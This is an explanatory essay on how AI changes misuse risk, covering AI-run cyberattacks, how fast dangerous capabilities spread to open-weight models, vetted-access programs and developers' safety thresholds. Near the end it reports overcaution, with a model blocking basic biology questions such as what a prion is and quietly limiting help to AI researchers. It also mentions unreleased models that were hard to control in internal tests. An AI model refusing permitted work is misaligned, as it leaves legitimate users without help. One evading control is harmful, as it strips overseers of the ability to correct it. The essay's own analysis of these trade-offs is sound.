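Attempts are cheap, and spending more on them improves the results. The Decoder reports that a long attempt at a range cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of leveling off. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brought a similar improvement. Two groups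 with the same model can differ in effective skill because one has more money.

These results provide little evidence about how models would perform against well-defended targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and, as AISI notes, no penalty for setting off alerts. In terms of Lohn's model, the chance of detection is zero. A model that makes hundreds of clumsy attempts may complete a range but still be easy to catch in a real company's network.

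Irregular's tests come nearer to measuring this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On the challenges that Irregular had rated hard, the success rate rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra. One of the flaws Astra found, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker run commands on the server.

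If a new model improved attackers' chances against each of ten real defenses as much as GPT-6 Astra improved on the hard challenges, their chance of getting past all ten would rise about four-thousandfold. This is only an illustration, since a test challenge isn't a layer of defense, but it shows why an improvement that looks moderate on a benchmark could matter a great deal against targets with several layers of defense.

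GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite", and failed against fully hardened targets. In a separate set of tests, it succeeded on every attempt at finding and exploiting flaws but scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. If that gap persists, AI will improve attackers' ability to break in before it improves their ability to stay hidden, which favors organizations that watch their networks closely.

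### Intrusions run by AI

Until recently, attackers mostly used AI to speed up human work. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google had still not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, but by November it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for newly published security fixes, worked out how to exploit the underlying flaws and attacked without human involvement. It apparently targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The attackers gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces, as one might expect from Irregular's results on evasion.

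One person or small group can now run a very large operation. ITPro describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider that reached subscribers' records. The attack compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Cases like these cast doubt on the estimate that AI does little to increase the number of attacks per attacker.

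Governments have seen the same change. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents carried out five attacks in Switzerland, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without causing major disruption. Italian officials saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has noted a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It found that the attacks used old weaknesses, such as missing or default passwords, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

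The use of old weaknesses suggests that attackers have gained more in scale than in skill. Two of the victims in the Swiss cases ran critical infrastructure, but this doesn't necessarily show greater skill. An electricity or water company has ordinary office computers as well as control systems, and breaking into the office computers doesn't give an attacker control of the electricity or water supply. The absence of major disruption is consistent with the attackers having reached only the office computers, though they may simply not have wanted to disrupt anything.

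Evidence about the kind of attacker is thinner. The Swiss agency doesn't know who was responsible for any of its five cases. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI has removed the advantage in skill that used to distinguish state hackers. Anthropic's examples include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Google's warning in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) is about reach, which is a more modest claim. A small group can attack as many organizations as a state does without being able to break into the best-defended ones, and no small group in these accounts has used AI to shut down a power grid.

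The most complete public list of cases is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a database that the security writer Daniel Miessler introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026).

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject. It also misses many incidents. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Those accounts, from one company alone, are several times as numerous as the incidents in the whole database for 2025, although one attacker can hold many accounts. The growing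 share of attacks in which AI did the hacking is probably more informative than the totals.

The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* doesn't measure how much AI helped the attackers, since a link to AI could mean anything from a translated ransom note to an intrusion that AI carried out by itself. The FBI's fraud figures don't measure this either.

### Finding flaws and patching them

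A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company may have prevented this by finding the flaw. Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, up from an average of eight per month in 2025 and 11 per month earlier in 2026. Better detection could explain some of that rise.

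Zero-days matter most for well-defended organizations, which install fixes quickly and so leave attackers few known flaws to use. For everyone else, the greater danger may come just after the software's maker publishes a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that 10,000 organizations use a program and that half of those still exposed install the fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to exploit the flaw, 625 organizations are still exposed when they are ready. If AI reduces that to one day, about 9,100 are still exposed, even if the number of attackers and their skill at getting past other defenses stay the same.

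Much of what attackers produce in a hurry doesn't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws in it on October 21, 2026. Otto reports that most of these exploits were useless and had probably come from AI. But attackers need only one that works, because they can copy it from each other.

Defenders can use the same models. When AISI had models examine its own computer systems, one found a misconfiguration that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. The search cost less than £150, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. Google has built one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

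A defender who finds a flaw first can close it to every attacker at once, which is one reason developers might give defenders early access to their strongest models. But after the software's maker publishes a fix, each organization still has to install it. A bank with a security team may do so the same day, while a small company without one may take months. The same models could therefore make the best-defended organizations safer while total small losses elsewhere keep rising.

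## How long does a dangerous capability stay with a few actors?

Giving defenders early access to a strong model helps only until attackers have an equally good one. That interval also determines how long a harm depends on a few very capable actors before it starts to depend on how many people try.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the cost of training to model how long a capability stays with a few actors. Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or *compute*, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

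### More actors, and a higher ceiling

The cost falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer calculations. In the model, a function f_h turns an investment of i dollars into a number of calculations, and a function f_a turns those calculations into performance, p. Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improving *compute efficiency*, which is how much performance a given amount of money buys. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys higher performance, which benefits the largest investors too.

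Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the calculations per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed by image-recognition algorithms halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Suppose the same rate applies to a dangerous capability that first appears in a model costing $1 billion to train. Suppose also that three actors have fixed budgets: a large developer with $1 billion, a smaller company with $10 million and an individual with $100,000.

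| | At the start | After 3.6 years | After 7.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with X | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Who can afford it | The developer | The developer and the company | All three |
| What the developer's $1 billion buys, at starting prices | $1 billion of training | $100 billion of training | $10 trillion of training |

By the time the company reaches X, the developer may have found a more dangerous capability, Y, that only it can use. The harm from X was also limited at first by what the developer could do, because no one else could cause it. Seven years later, anyone with $100,000 can attempt it, so the number of willing people matters, as it did when the imaginary laboratory's weapon leaked.

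In general, if the cost falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with 1/k of the leader's budget is log k / log r years behind. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the company would reach X after two years instead of 3.6, but the developer would still have a hundred times the company's budget. Faster progress can therefore shorten the warning time without bringing followers closer to the leader in ability.

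The example assumes that budgets stay the same, but leading developers have been doubling their spending on training about every two years. At that rate, the company would take about three months longer to reach each year's new capabilities than it took to reach the previous year's. Leaders also keep many of their best algorithms secret, which should delay the company further.

The assumption that people can use only models they have trained themselves is much less realistic. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the individual with $100,000 gets the capability without paying for the training. The seven-year wait then shrinks to the time it takes somebody to release a comparable open-weight model.

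### The interval in 2026

A dangerous capability now usually stays with a few actors for well under a year. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from Britain's AISI.

| What the tests cover | How far the best open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
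| General ability | 4 months, on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Single hacking skills | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in offensive hacking, according to The Decoder, so the cyber estimates agree fairly well. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which suggests that the gap has narrowed.

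There seems to be no comparable measurement for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions that closed models lead by around four months, but this matches Epoch AI's general figure and may not be specific to biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. SecureBio did measure how often models refuse dangerous biological questions. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. In biology, an open-weight release may therefore matter more because it answers questions a closed model would refuse than because it matches the closed model's knowledge.

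A lag in months can make the followers look closer than they are. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch AI's general lag of four months likewise corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its own index, or about seven months of progress at the closed frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) says the four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored below a closed Google model that was already five months old.

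A sudden jump by the leaders makes the lag even harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, released to some users in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones, one should match Mythos Preview toward the end of 2026. If they keep improving at their old rate, it will take until about the middle of 2027.

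Actors can still do damage with models that lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Why the lag differs between fields

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so the longer figure is probably a better estimate of the lag on new problems.

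Developers also put more effort into some abilities than others. The AI company Doubleword examined 18 measures and found that open models' lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most other measures had grown moderately. Hacking and coding require similar skills, so progress in coding could spread the ability to hack even if no developer intended it.

AI capabilities in biology depend more on data that few people have. A general language model can learn from text on the internet, but measurements of how cells or proteins behave have to come from laboratories. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Cheaper chips won't help rivals reproduce measurements that a company spent years collecting and keeps private.

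A dangerous capability might never be limited to the largest developers, because some biological tools need little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, took about a thousandth of the compute used for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A small group could be the first to build a dangerous tool of this kind, and watching the largest developers would then give no warning.

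### Will small budgets catch up?

The argument for convergence is that each additional dollar buys less improvement, so cheap models will eventually be nearly as good as expensive ones. GLM-5.3 looks like an example. In August 2026, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* raised the question of how such a small model could match the leading public American ones. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, attributed every gain over the previous version to post-training, the training that comes after a model's initial learning from text. If post-training can produce such gains, a developer trying to catch up may not need to pay for a larger base model.

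This argument needs more than diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Those returns diminish steeply, but a developer with a hundred times a rival's budget stays exactly 20 points ahead however cheap compute becomes, because lower prices raise both developers' scores equally. The gap closes only if scores flatten faster than that, for instance because they approach a maximum.

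Some tasks have a maximum level of performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Writing a believable scam email may be similar, in which case the leaders' advantage in that kind of fraud will disappear. But an attacker trying to get past ten defenses competes with people who are improving them, so a small advantage can keep its value. The frontier on Epoch AI's general index has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, without leveling off.

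The measured lag gives the convergence argument little support outside coding and hacking. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The title of Doubleword's *Prediction* gives December 3, 2026 as the date an open model would reach the frontier, but the average lag it found over the 18 measures had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. GLM-5.3 was still six or seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Leading developers can apply the same post-training methods to their larger base models, and any models they keep unreleased would make the true lag longer than outsiders can measure.

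If the lag is constant, followers never catch up with the leaders, but they still reach each dangerous capability a few months later, so the lag would not reassure someone worried about harms that grow with the number of actors.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

Both effects are easy to measure in RSA encryption. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The number's length in bits indicates how hard this is, and researchers have competed for decades to factor a published list of challenge numbers.

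The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. That calculation took roughly 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier on Security, *RSA-250 Factored*, 2020). On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced the factorization of an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) for both 2026 factorizations, and the calculations used idle machines.

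The agents reduced the need for specialized programming far more than the need for hardware. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says that the 896-bit run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. An AI company has that many to spare, but a hobbyist doesn't. A 1,024-bit key would be about 30 times harder by the standard formula for the method, requiring roughly 900 GPU-years. A large company or a government could manage that with 11,000 GPUs in a month. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that other agents had found ways to lower the cost further.

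Hobbyists do eventually gain capabilities that only a few actors once had. A 512-bit number was first factored in 1999. In September 2026, McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, described factoring keys of that size on a desktop computer for fun. By then, the access effect had brought the 1999 feat within reach of one person at home, and the performance effect had raised the record to 896 bits.

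None of this endangers the 2,048-bit keys now in general use. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, and attributes the new records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough. McPherrin notes that the web abandoned 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago, long before anyone was known to have factored one. Defenders had plenty of warning and an easy remedy, since a longer key adds little work for its user but multiplies the attacker's work enormously. But longer keys can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, or devices that nobody has updated.

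### When a head start is enough

Most defenders will have months before a dangerous capability spreads. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wide spread the *critical period*. Suppose the leading developer takes a month to notice that its model can find a new kind of software flaw and another month to give defenders access, and the defenders then need three months to find and repair the flaws that matter. This takes five months in total, so the defenders finish a month early if open-weight models are six months behind, and a month late if they are four months behind.

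Allowing a month to notice a dangerous capability may be optimistic. Pilz and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is in public use, when attackers could discover them first. In that case there may be no head start.

A head start helps defenders most when one repair protects many people and a stronger model can find any flaw a weaker one would, as with much software. Large developers may also be able to run more copies of their models than attackers can, so they could search more code even after attackers' models catch up. But a head start over criminals doesn't protect against the leading developer itself, or against a state that has stolen its model.

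Biology may be an exception because a better model doesn't necessarily produce a defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. Even if it found a cure, testing, manufacturing and distributing it could take longer than the lag between closed and open models. Dangerous biological design may therefore be an *offense-dominant capability*, one that helps attackers more than defenders.

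Attackers also have to do physical work. NTI still considers the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out a significant constraint. If a group takes two years to turn a design into a weapon, defenders have two more years than the lag between models suggests. Defenders can also prepare measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as better screening of DNA orders. According to *Five Things*, OpenAI has begun to supply GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to biodefense partners, so at least one developer thinks a head start in biology is worth having.

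Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to delay the spread of offense-dominant capabilities, including tighter control over who can obtain large amounts of compute. Compute controls could slow the spread of general-purpose models with dangerous biological knowledge, but they would do little about a specialized tool that needs only as much compute as AlphaFold did.

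## Who should get access to which capabilities?

Control over computing power limits who can build a model with a dangerous capability. A developer that has built one must decide who may use it, and for what. Cheap controls that stop only some misuse can work well against harms that add up over many incidents, but keeping a capability from nearly everyone may be justified when a single success is enough to cause the harm.

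### Limits, prices and bans

Suppose a chatbot company tries to reduce fraud by limiting each account to 100 conversations a day. A scammer who used to hold 20,000 conversations a day from one account can no longer do so, but a scammer with 400 accounts can still hold 40,000. The limit will do little to stop large operations until the company makes accounts harder to open. Bans have the same weakness when a scammer can replace a banned account in a minute.

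Raising prices is a less targeted way to limit misuse. Suppose a scammer pays one cent for each conversation a chatbot conducts, and 1 in 2,000 brings in $1,000. The average conversation then earns 50 cents, so the company selling access would have to raise its price fiftyfold to make the scam unprofitable, and every student and small business would pay the higher price too. A small increase would stop only the scams that were barely profitable.

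Banks and social media platforms can often do more, because they see the harm itself. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for a day can stop a scam even if the scammer wrote the messages with an open-weight model run at home. Anderljung and Hazell give a similar example, in which platforms identify sexual deepfakes and stop people from sharing them.

### When a blunt restriction is worth its cost

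A measure that makes misuse harder usually makes some legitimate use harder too, which Anderljung and Hazell call the *misuse-use tradeoff*. Measures that act closer to the capability itself tend to block more legitimate use. If a developer stops its model from writing anything about violence, it blocks some threats, but it also stops a novelist from using the model to write a murder scene. Removing a single threatening post affects only the person who posted it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer the later, narrower measures unless the possible harm is so severe that even a blunt restriction would do more good than harm.

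Suppose a restriction causes ten million legitimate users $10 worth of trouble each, or $100 million in total. If it prevents $20 million of fraud, it isn't worth having. If it halves a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that would cost a trillion dollars, it saves an average of $5 billion a year. The restriction would still be worthwhile if that estimate were ten times too high.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, expresses less concern about models behind an API, even in biology. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and that the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is plausible for hacking, where attacks are frequent and vary in size, but weaker for pathogens, because the first successful misuse anyone notices could be an epidemic.

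To prevent a harm that takes only one success, a developer can check users' identities, vet their work, limit help in dangerous fields to approved users, or withhold the capability altogether. Much of the benefit comes from having fewer users. Suppose one user in a million wants to start an epidemic, and each of them has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding with a model's help. If 100 million people have the model, 100 of them will try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If instead only 1,000 trained biologists have it, and they are malicious as rarely as everyone else but a hundred times likelier to succeed, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

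However, people who want to misuse a capability have more reason than most to apply for it. If even one attacker gets through the vetting, the chance of an epidemic returns to 10%, the same as with public release, even though the program's other 999 members are harmless.

### Whom the developers' thresholds name

The three leading American developers each publish a framework that sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Most of their misuse thresholds specify the kind of actor a model would help.

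| Developer and threshold | Actor named | What the threshold mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Barrier to entry |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "a well-resourced team" | Barrier to reaching a high ceiling |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "novice" actors | Barrier to entry |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "an expert", or no human at all | Ceiling of harm |
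| OpenAI, hacking, High | None | Number of attacks |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | "unilateral actors", in the stated risk | Ceiling of harm |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | Barrier to entry |
| Google, hacking | None | Severe harm of any kind |

OpenAI's two hacking thresholds come closest to separating scale from skill. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many operations attackers can run. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, because one attacker could then cause a catastrophe.

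Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is harder to classify. The team it describes might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top programs. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that replaced the specialist would bring a very destructive weapon within reach of more groups, but it might do little for a state laboratory that already employs such specialists.

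OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is more clearly about increasing the harm the most capable actors can do, since it covers helping an expert make a new weapon. A model also crosses the threshold by carrying out the whole process without a human, which would put such weapons within reach of less skilled people.

None of these thresholds mentions states. Anthropic added one that did in March 2025, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but its current table has no equivalent. The table also has no threshold for hacking, although hacking is a main reason Anthropic gives for restricting some of its models.

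Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, argues that developers concentrate on novices because novices are easy to test. A researcher can give beginners a chatbot and measure how far they get. Sørensen discusses a Danish government assessment from June 2026, which found that AI gives people without professional training a limited advantage and competent actors a significant one. The thresholds for experts and well-resourced teams partly address this criticism, but developers still need a way to find out when a model has crossed them.

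Additive harms mostly fall outside the frameworks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.9 billion in total, far below the dollar threshold.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it didn't meet these criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive", while accepting that society must provide part of the defense. Google has kept an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The small, fading effects found in experiments somewhat support OpenAI's decision, but those experiments didn't test what happens when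 a developer covertly persuades its own hundred million users.

None of the thresholds depends on how many people would gain access. Google comes closest by considering the scope of a release when it judges the remaining risk, and it notes that small, private releases may be much less dangerous than large, public ones. Anthropic recommends developers show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But an increase of one in a billion per person, which would look insignificant, adds up to a 5% chance of catastrophe across fifty million users.

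Crossing a threshold also binds the companies less firmly than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

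### Who got in

Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger biological safeguards in 2025. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs. OpenAI later rated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, which NTI's *Risky Business* describes as precautionary. The public could use both models, with filters on dangerous requests. In 2026, the companies began to offer selected users versions with fewer filters.

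OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for security work, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says that individuals went through an automated identity check, while organizations could apply for a limited partnership. Willison (2026) reports that the check involved a photograph of a government-issued ID.

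OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access available by May, using a published flaw in common web software as the example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw and offered to check for vulnerable versions instead. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the code and a test server to run it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, would try the code on a live system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it didn't expect this version to be much better at hacking than the ordinary one.

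In August, OpenAI divided the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. CyberScoop describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who can use it for work such as finding flaws and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for more advanced red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. They received it through Project Glasswing, a program for defenders that Anthropic runs with the US government and later extended to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic also invites life scientists to apply through a separate verification program, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By September, Google also kept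 the version of a model that was most capable at hacking behind a separate access tier, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

An identity check probably does more against fraud than against biological weapons. A scammer who wants 400 accounts needs 400 identities, and a banned scammer can't easily return. But neither a passport nor professional credentials show what someone plans to do. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and the Danish assessment estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses.

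Vetting is easier in security work than in biology, because a developer can ask whether the customer owns the system or has the owner's permission to test it. Sørensen points out that in biology, a competent attacker can ask the same questions about purifying and storing proteins that thousands of honest scientists ask every day. A developer could require approval from an employer or a safety board, but that would exclude many independent researchers. Denmark leaves part of this judgment to the state by requiring researchers who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses to ask the authorities whether they need a license.

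### A head start of a few days

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how short the period of restricted access can be. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold.

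Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program. Paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws that matter, a head start of a few days helps them little.

The more important restriction limited what the public version would do. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced security work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. Defenders therefore keep their advantage only as long as the safeguards on the public version work. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around those safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. These figures don't include the effect of OpenAI's separate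 filters and monitoring.

Early access also helps only the defenders who receive it, and small organizations often have no security team to apply for it. OpenAI has tried to address this with $1 billion of subsidized access, training and support, to be used within six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that organizations short of resources have priority.

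### What it cost legitimate researchers

Biologists were the worst affected. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed those requests to a less capable model. It had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the block allowed it to release the model for everything else. The decision illustrates Anderljung and Hazell's argument for blunt restrictions.

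The block affected even very basic questions. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 handed over to the weaker model when asked what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to Sørensen, SpliceCraft, a tool for designing DNA constructs, can no longer use a frontier model. Some affected users were hobbyists, who would find it hard to qualify for a program aimed at professional scientists.

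According to IntuitionLabs, an August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to the weaker model by roughly 85%. Unless the new filters let through many more dangerous requests, most of those the old filters diverted were harmless. Researchers therefore spent about two months without help that Anthropic later decided it could safely give. Withholding that help may still have been reasonable to avoid a small chance of an epidemic, but better filters at launch would probably have given researchers much of it from the start.

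Programmers also lost some time. Anthropic acknowledged that a new filter against hacking flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work not obviously related to security, including long tasks an agent was doing by itself.

Anthropic also quietly limited what Fable 5 would do for people developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in this way "appalling". Researchers who don't know about the limit may trust a worse answer, whereas a biologist who knows that a filter has replaced the model can rephrase the question or apply for access.

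Companies that get a strong model first gain an advantage over competitors, so whoever controls access has considerable economic power. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a dispute over the US government's role in deciding who gets access. Investors and executives wanted published rules instead of case-by-case judgments. One founder warned that developers might learn to game any benchmark the rules relied on.

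### Actors whom user restrictions don't bind

The controls described so far apply to users and are meant to stop weak actors, such as a small terrorist group that wants help with a virus, from gaining a dangerous ability. AI could also give far more power to people who already have a great deal of it and who would not have to pass an identity check. A head of government might use it to overturn the constitution, or to watch a whole population so closely that no opposition could form. The head of an AI company might use its strongest model to seize power.

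This harm depends on what the most capable actor can do, so a developer could refuse every terrorist in the world without reducing the danger. Successfully blocking dangerous requests from the public is therefore poor evidence that a developer has dealt with misuse as a whole.

A developer can write limits into a contract with a government but has little power to enforce them. A government that can choose among several suppliers is bound only by the limits of the most permissive one. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over such limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows broad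 military use, including surveillance of Americans.

Developers have access to models that nobody outside can use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 was noticeably better than Anthropic's released models, but the improvement was smaller than the one Claude Mythos had brought earlier in the year.

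By November the gap had grown much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release these models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

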